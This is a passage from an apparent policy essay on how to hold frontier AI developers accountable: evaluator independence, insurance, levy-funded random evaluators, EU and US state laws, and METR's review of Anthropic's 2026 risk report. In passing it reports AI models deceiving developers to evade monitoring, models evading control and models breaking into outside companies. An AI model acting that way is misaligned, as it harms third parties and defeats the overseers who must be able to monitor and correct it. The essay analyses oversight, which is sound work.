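| California (SB 813) | Protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet the standards of a body accredited by the attorney general | Failed |
| Connecticut | Lets the consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years | Law since spring 2026 |
| Virginia | Directs a state commission to study IVOs | Study ordered |
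| US House (FRONTIER Act) | Requires the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

Certification in Connecticut helps a company in court but doesn't protect it completely. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom favours a rebuttable presumption, which means a court would assume that a certified company had taken proper care unless the person suing it proved otherwise.

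AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these measures. A developer could ask several verifiers how they would approach the job and hire the most lenient. The legal benefit makes this worse, because a company that wants a certificate mainly to use in court has little reason to pay for a demanding verifier. The small number of large developers adds to the problem. If six of them shared five verifiers, most verifiers would have only one large client.

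Supporters can reply that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence. This threat deters leniency only if the government notices it often enough. Suppose leniency brings a verifier $10 million a year in extra profit, and its licence is worth $50 million. On average, leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 10/50, or 20%, a year.

A government that judged verifiers only by outcomes would rarely reach 20%, because the worst outcomes are rare. A company with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, and a company ten times safer has about a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence of which company had the better verifier. Outcome-based licensing works much better for frequent harms, such as leaks of personal data, than for catastrophes. For catastrophes, the government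 would have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, which would require some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

Another reply is that companies want credible certificates, because their customers would ignore one from a verifier known to be lenient. This is probably true of banks and hospitals that buy AI, but it is less true of the general public. Customers also care more about whether a product works for them than about risks to everyone else.

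The most convincing reply is to accept the objection and change the design. The state could still license verifiers but assign one to each developer at random from the licensed list. Verifiers would then not need to win developers' business. They could still compete if, for instance, those that did best in backchecks received more places in the next draw. This change would barely affect Hadfield's main argument, that private specialists can update methods faster than a legislature can.

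### Insurers who lose money when they are wrong

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance. The insurer sets the premium according to how likely it thinks a company is to cause harm, and can refuse to cover a company that won't improve. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims, so it will want a strict inspector even though the AI company ultimately pays for one.

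Steam boiler inspection is an encouraging precedent. Koivula and Tlaie report that a boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, and that more than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the first of the organisations now known as TÜV, which still inspect German cars. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in the United States in 1866, also both inspected and insured boilers.

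Insurers can also pay for safety measures that no single client would. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street gets most of that benefit, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out. The insurer of several AI companies might pay for a better test that all of them could use. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests linking premiums to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers charge careful drivers less.

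The main difficulty is that insurers bear only part of the largest losses. Suppose an AI company has a policy that pays up to $1 billion, and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. An inspection programme that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payment by only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't buy it. The policy would have to cover more than $10 billion for the programme to save the insurer more than it cost.

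An industry can insure against very large losses if its members share the risk. Every American nuclear reactor must have $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must each contribute up to a fixed amount. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. AI companies could agree to a similar arrangement, which would give each of them a reason to care how the others behaved. But a catastrophe might bankrupt the companies that were supposed to pay, and nobody can insure against human extinction.

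Insurers also have little data on AI failures. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs were dangerous, and one explosion rarely affected another boiler. A fault in a widely used AI model could produce claims from thousands of clients on the same day. Several insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

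Some insurers are moving the other way. HSB, the descendant of the Hartford boiler company and now part of Munich Re, sells AI liability insurance to small businesses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* lists HSB's own examples of what it covers, including a slip caused by an AI-controlled heating system and water damage from a chatbot's instructions for installing an appliance. This cover is useful, but the claims will give HSB almost no information about models that evade their developers' control.

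Insurers also need information from the companies they insure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this their most fundamental problem. Insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. An insurer that prices a policy from the company's risk report relies on the same document as its other readers, though it has a better reason to ask questions. If insurance were compulsory, the insurer could also refuse to sell a policy until the company answered, which would give it more leverage than most evaluators have.

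If insurers hired the existing evaluators, old personal ties could also return. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member whose connections Bak-Coleman describes, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. Holding both positions is not improper, but a regulator that counted an insurer's opinion and METR's as separate checks should know about the overlap.

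Compulsory insurance is worth having for ordinary harms, because insurers have good incentives when the policy covers most of the loss. For catastrophes, a levy that funds randomly assigned evaluators is better, because it works even if nobody can price the risk, and evaluators are paid the same whatever they find.

### A workable scheme

The scheme below combines the levy with the parts of the Gujarat reform that seem to have mattered most. The figures are illustrative but specific enough to debate.

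**Fee schedule.** Each company pays 0.1% of its revenue from general-purpose AI, with a minimum of $5 million a year for any company that trains models above a set amount of computing power. The money goes into one fund. Evaluators receive a flat fee for each type of assessment, whatever they find, and the fund sets it by asking what thorough work costs. In Gujarat, the average fee was well below the cost of a proper audit. A levy of $68 million could be divided like this:

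| Use | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Three assessments at $15 million each | $45 million |
| Backchecks and planted faults | $12 million |
| Reserve for years when revenue falls | $8 million |
| Administration | $3 million |

At $500,000 a person, each assessment would employ 30 people. Three such teams at each of six companies would require 540 people, and there may not be that many qualified people in the world. The fund is likely to run out of skilled people before it runs out of money, so it should begin with one assessment per company and spend some of the remaining money on training. Accenture's investment could help if the people it trains are free to work for other evaluators later.

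A public body keeps a separate list of eligible evaluators for each subject, since an expert on biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents. Evaluators need strong security and a record of good technical work, and they can't be owned by an AI company. Eligibility also depends on which company is being assessed. An evaluator whose main donor holds a large stake in Anthropic can assess Meta but not Anthropic. Accenture would be ineligible to assess Anthropic and perhaps several other companies, since a consulting firm of its size does business with much of the industry. Their staff must disclose recent jobs and any talks about future ones, which closes some of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard.

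The fund draws an evaluator at random in public, using a number that nobody can predict or control, such as the result of a later state lottery. Companies may object to an evaluator on security grounds, but the public body decides whether the objection is valid. If a company could reject one of five listed evaluators without giving a reason, it could cut the strictest evaluator's chance of selection from 20% to zero.

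Each evaluator serves a fixed three-year term at a company and cannot return for the next three years. Only the public body can end a term early, and it must publish its reasons. Once a company has three teams, their terms should end in different years so that two experienced teams always remain. Because there are only a few companies, evaluators will eventually return to the same ones, but no company will decide when that happens.

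**Backchecks.** The fund draws a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, after an outsider has stored copies of all the records. If the first evaluator was careless with ten of an assessment's 50 tests, a random sample of ten has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the evaluator was careless with only two, the chance falls to 36%, so backchecks are much better at deterring general laziness than at finding a single crucial omission. Planted faults can test for omissions, and any accuracy bonus should depend on these faults because the fund knows the right answer.

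Companies could adopt most of this voluntarily, which would give them a good answer to the charge that they had hired a friendly evaluator. But a voluntary scheme will break down once the draw selects an evaluator that a company is determined to keep out.

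## Giving a body outside the industry the power to compel and punish

The levy scheme needs a public body to keep the list of evaluators, run the draw and overrule a company that objects without good reason. That body could fail too if it hired too many people from the industry or its staff leaked their plans, as the inspectors overseeing KPMG did. A second body could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second, and so on.

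### The regress of guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who put their wives under guard, asked who would guard the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007).

Hurwicz starts from the fact that people can break rules. A set of rules may look stable because nobody can gain by switching to another permitted move, but still fail because somebody can gain by cheating. In his account, enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than obeying. Under the White House accord, for example, a company could hire a capable auditor and then withhold one damaging log. Whether the accord works depends on what would happen to that company.

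Hurwicz thought the chain of guards could be finite. Some people enforce rules because they believe in them, and he calls them "intervenors" if they also have the power to discipline other guards. Voters can end the chain by removing an official who tolerates corruption, which gives the next official a selfish reason to behave. Ambition can also help. In one of his examples, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers.

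The chain can form a circle, as when one guard protects a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes people truthful. That is a big assumption, since the three guards could also agree to split the treasure. Unlike in a circular check, no guard in his circle pays another or controls another's access. If the second guard needed the first one's permission to look, the circle would provide very little protection.

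Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more practical answer in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They worried that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years may become too comfortable, so they wanted to give a public interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to go to court. If the regulator ignored a violation, the group could sue the company. Other groups could compete to replace one that became lazy or corrupt.

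In AI, this might mean giving a watchdog the same incident reports and unredacted risk reports that a regulator receives. Companies would object, fairly, that more readers mean more leaks, but security clearances for two or three named people would remove much of that risk. Shared donors would weaken the competition between watchdogs, so before choosing a group, a regulator should ask who its donors are and what share of its funding each provides.

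Michael Power, an accounting scholar, gave a warning in *The Audit Society* (1997) that applies to all these schemes. Auditors often inspect an organisation's control systems because these leave tidy records, while the quality of the work itself is hard to measure. The organisation learns to produce the records, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. For example, if an AI company's policy is to review its monitoring alarms every month, an auditor can confirm that 12 reviews took place without learning whether the alarms would detect anything. One way to spot a ritual is to ask the auditor beforehand which findings would lead to a failing report.

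### A test for the end of the chain

The chain should include a body that the industry can't defund, deny access or shut down, and that others can challenge. To pass this test, the body must be able to pay its staff, obtain the logs and exist next year even if every AI company stopped cooperating tomorrow. Someone else must also be able to hold it to account if it ignores a serious warning.

The table shows the main candidates in early December 2026.

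| Body or law | What it can demand | What it can punish | What it still gets from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | Models and permission to test them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it tests by agreement | Nothing | Models, technical help and permission |
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to models, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to withdraw a model | Most of the evidence |
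| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | The content of the framework and the reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same, plus compulsory fees |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar documents; a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Penalties that the attorney general can seek | The framework that the auditor applies, plus compulsory fees |
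| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing directly | Compliance itself |

### Institutes that test by agreement

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the priorities of the president's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI therefore sees unreleased models from all five companies. But the arrangement is voluntary, so it would immediately fail the access part of the test.

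The rules for this testing are also hard to challenge, because the public can't read them. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, although several large technology companies had travelled to Washington to review a draft. The framework was still unpublished in September, after the administration had finalised it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There is good reason to hide some test details from companies, which could train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify withholding the framework from the public after showing companies a draft.

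A later administration could also close or redirect CAISI, because Congress has not written the centre into law. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would do that, and the House science committee advanced it in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A permanent budget would be worthwhile, but CAISI would still need the companies' permission for access unless Congress also gave it the power to demand it.

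The UK AI Security Institute has a stronger reputation for technical work, and taxpayers fund it. But it also lacks the legal power to demand a model or delay a release, so OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified the final safeguards. The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members in nine countries and the European Union are agreeing on common methods (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Agreement between two member institutes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two institutes that developed their methods separately.

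### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

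Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. It commits them to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, so a refusal to sign makes the AI Office's work somewhat less convenient but doesn't reduce its authority.

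The fines are large enough to matter. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be around $2 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every eight minutes. Suppose a company could gain $20 million by skipping a test it had promised to run. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain, but a $2 billion fine would if the chance of paying was above 1%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company might commit many violations at once, but these complications don't make up for such a large difference between the fines.

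The AI Office does better on the test than any other candidate. The EU budget funds it, the law gives it access, and abolishing its powers would take a vote of the European Parliament and the member states. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a dangerous model, and a business that builds products on a model can file a complaint. Companies can appeal fines in court, but the Act gives public interest groups no equivalent right to take a developer to court if the office does nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably want more for that reason.

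The EU AI Act's biggest gap concerns models that never reach European customers. Its duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own staff in San Francisco use. Companies can also threaten to delay European launches, or ask the US government to press their case in trade talks. They can't withdraw the AI Office's budget, but they may make its political superiors nervous about using its powers.

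### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement covers some of what European law leaves out. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that lies in its risk report can be breaking the law.

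The law follows an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended to the state. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies verify the claims. So far the law is much stronger on trust than on verification. ARI, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that there is no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. Even the Carnegie Endowment's generally supportive report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), accepts that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system.

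New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments signed in March brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The legislature had passed a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry. The final law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience examining reluctant banks.

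Illinois brought the audits back in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026 despite opposition from much of the technology industry. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the campaign against it. From 2028, outside auditors will check every year whether each large developer follows its own framework. Power's warning applies here, because a company with a vague framework will find it easy to comply, while one that promised to run 40 demanding tests and finished 39 may fail. The state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for what each framework must contain.

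New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the system, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). As with the levy proposed earlier, a company can't stop paying these charges when it dislikes a decision. But the money covers administration, and companies still deal with their own auditors.

All three laws do badly on challenge, because only the attorney general can enforce them and private parties cannot sue (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). An attorney general may be short of staff or running for governor with donations from the industry. A narrow right to go to court would avoid most of the weak claims that opponents of private lawsuits usually say would overwhelm companies. For example, an accredited public interest group could ask a court to order the attorney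 general to explain, within 60 days, why a specific incident did not lead to an investigation.

### The White House accord

Under the accord's new deadlines, each of the six companies is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and should have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. On board oversight, the companies promised only that they "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

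Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it is unclear what it could do to a company that failed to take responsibility.

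The Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish AI companies indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might have a similar case against a company that publicly claimed to have an independent auditor but quietly limited what the auditor could see. This theory is untested for AI safety, and it would work best if the companies made specific promises. The accord's text is vague, so the timetables due in December will matter more.

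The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Consultation is welcome, but it doesn't give these groups the auditors' reports or the right to act on them. In a related concern, Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) who audits the auditors. She would profit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is still reasonable, and the accord's published deadlines don't resolve it.

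### Checks that need no permission

Some checks work without a company's consent, and they can begin before any government institute has strong powers.

SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the relevant risks, so a software engineer who finds an alarming log may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to METR.

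Whatever the truth about the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, a colleague who wants to report a danger can lawfully report it to a state prosecutor, who may not understand the evidence. The colleague would not be protected for reporting it to an evaluator who would understand it. California could fix this by letting the attorney general name evaluators who may receive protected reports. European rules are somewhat broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

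Anyone with an account can look for faults in a public model, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven large developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, who risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

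A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so a legal safe harbour would be better. It might shield researchers from lawsuits and bans over their research if they follow published rules, protect other people's data and report dangerous faults privately first. Companies worry that criminals would pose as researchers. The rules could require registration with a university or a public body, which would stop casual abuse, though determined criminals would ignore the terms of service with or without a safe harbour.

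European law on large social media platforms goes further than a safe harbour, which doesn't give access to internal records. A public authority can approve researchers, and the platform must then give them data. A similar law for AI could cover samples of real conversations, with personal details removed. The company would still extract the data but would no longer decide who could see them.

California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of an incident also limits what developers must report. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers might not have to report a break-in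 like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies months before anyone there knew, and a 15-day clock that starts on discovery would not have started. To get around this, a regulator should collect reports from victims as well as developers. Comparing the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how much both miss. Suppose that developers report 20 incidents, victims report 15, and six are on both lists. The developers found six of the victims' 15, or 40%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total is:

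20 / 0.4 = 50

The two lists contain 29 different incidents, so about 21 of the estimated 50 would be on neither. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that the lists are independent. But large incidents are probably more likely to appear on both, in which case the true total would be higher than 50. Even so, a regulator with this estimate would know more about shared failures than anyone knows now.

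The public may never see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Beginning in 2027, the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries. Secrecy makes companies more willing to report, but evaluators need the details to improve their tests. Aviation deals with this by separating investigators, who publish what went wrong, from the people who assign blame.

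Judges' salaries don't depend on the AI industry, so courts can demand documents from AI companies without needing to stay on good terms with them. But many cases end in a confidential settlement, and the public never learns what the documents showed. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

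That presumption deals with missing evidence better than anything in the current evaluation agreements. When a company declines an evaluator's request, readers have to guess why. In court, refusing would weaken its case, so it has a reason to produce the evidence unless the evidence would hurt its case more than the presumption. The rules cover harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, but offer much less against a risk that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

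### Applying the test to governments

Public bodies don't depend on AI companies for permission in the way that METR does, but they have dependencies of their own.

Staff are the most obvious tie to the industry. The UK institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few others could have built it so quickly. Christiano moved the other way, leading safety work at CAISI's predecessor before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed in the Carnegie report on SB 53, one now works for the California office that receives incident reports, one for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and two for Coefficient Giving. The one at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also co-led the expert report that gave California its "trust but verify" approach.

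*Trust but Verify* discloses all of these moves, and it isn't improper for a legal scholar to take a new job. But officials and advisers who expect to work in the industry may avoid proposals that companies would strongly oppose. A two-year cooling-off period would help, but it would also make the public job less attractive, so the government would have to pay more. If the rule halved the number of qualified recruits, it could easily do more harm than the modest conflict it removed.

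Governments are also customers of AI companies. In 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a separate designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

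The Pentagon's position has some basis. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and an army has good reason not to rely on a tool that its supplier can change. An evaluator should have the same worry about a login that the company can switch off. But a buyer can deal with that worry by choosing another supplier, and the California court thought the government had gone well beyond this.

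The dispute matters for layered accountability because the same government tests Anthropic's models and oversees its compliance with the accord. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. If CAISI published a harsh report on Claude or a mild one on a favoured supplier, some readers would suspect revenge or favouritism, even if its scientists were honest. Outsiders could more easily judge whether a report was honest if CAISI ran the same published tests on every company and if nobody who buys AI for the government could see or edit a report before release.

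Governments also use AI and compete with each other over it, which can bias their oversight. An intelligence agency may want a model's best hacking methods for itself, which gives it reason to test for them carefully but say little about what it finds. A government that sees AI as a race against China may hesitate to delay a domestic company's model. A second government can partly correct for this. An official in Washington who wanted a particular verdict on Claude couldn't order the institute in London or the AI Office in Brussels to reach it, although both might feel diplomatic pressure.

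Hurwicz named voters as one way to end the regress, and the AI industry is now spending heavily on political messages to them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The money supports opposing sides, which is healthier than the whole industry backing one, but politicians on either side may end up owing favours to an AI company.

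CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how federal officials have opposed state laws on frontier AI out of concern about overregulation. Congress could override all three state laws with one weaker national law. A national law that kept the strongest parts of each would be simpler for companies and harder to evade. Until such a law exists, the state laws are valuable partly because a company that persuades one governor still has to deal with the other two.

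The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, has drawn complaints about conflicts of interest because some members have ties to technology companies. Its rules partly address this by requiring members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, and by allowing no more than two to share an affiliation. Supporters can also argue that a panel without industry experience would know less about the systems it describes. The panel has no power over any company, so a compromised member could distort a summary of the evidence but couldn't block a fine. The panel could also adopt the American cardiologists' rule and stop members with a relevant tie from voting on the findings concerned.

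## A full assessment worked through on Anthropic's 2026 risk report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, covering February to July 15. By early November, METR had published reviews of two of its sections and a longer assessment of how much AI speeds up research at the company. Few safety claims by an AI company have had this much outside attention, so the case shows how much assurance a fairly good set of layered checks provides.

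### What Anthropic claimed, and who checked it

Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident in this rating because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was the lapse in these filters, though most news coverage led on misalignment. The filters, called classifiers, automatically stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic published its previous risk report during that time,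 and an outsider with only that report could not have found the gap.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassments the company reported, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

The internal review is harder to find than it was a year earlier. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models, and Anthropic published a separate review by two named employees alongside METR's. It does not seem to have published a separate staff review in August 2026. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does describe how the company reviews models before its own staff use them, and it includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is about two pages long.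 Claude may have found real mistakes, and people can check them. But the section assesses whether Claude models are misaligned, and a misaligned model might well approve a report that cleared it, so Claude's approval is least informative if Claude is misaligned.

METR's October review covers misalignment and its November review covers automated research. METR did not review the biological weapons section. The misalignment claim had at most three checks: Anthropic's own assessment, Claude's review and METR's review.

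### What METR did

Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

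The work on acceleration was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from August 12 to October 29 and took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly for data analysis.

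In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in pace, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

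The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

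In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That was sensible, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from figures in the private one that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative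 than "less than two".

METR is right about this. Both 1.2 and 1.97 are less than two, so a reader of the public version could not tell which was closer to Anthropic's own estimate. The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high is a reasonable defence of the wording. But the public sentence turned an important doubt in the private version into a reassurance.

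METR's doubling in October does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the two figures measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's claim as a comparison with the same research done without AI. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, then AI alone raised the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the earlier rate

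That is still below two. A comparison with no AI would give a higher figure, because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier period, but nobody has published how much that AI helped them.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR thinks the July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

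Without METR, the public would probably not have known how close the company's private estimate was to two. This is the clearest case in the stack of an outside check adding information the company had left out.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence on acceleration, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

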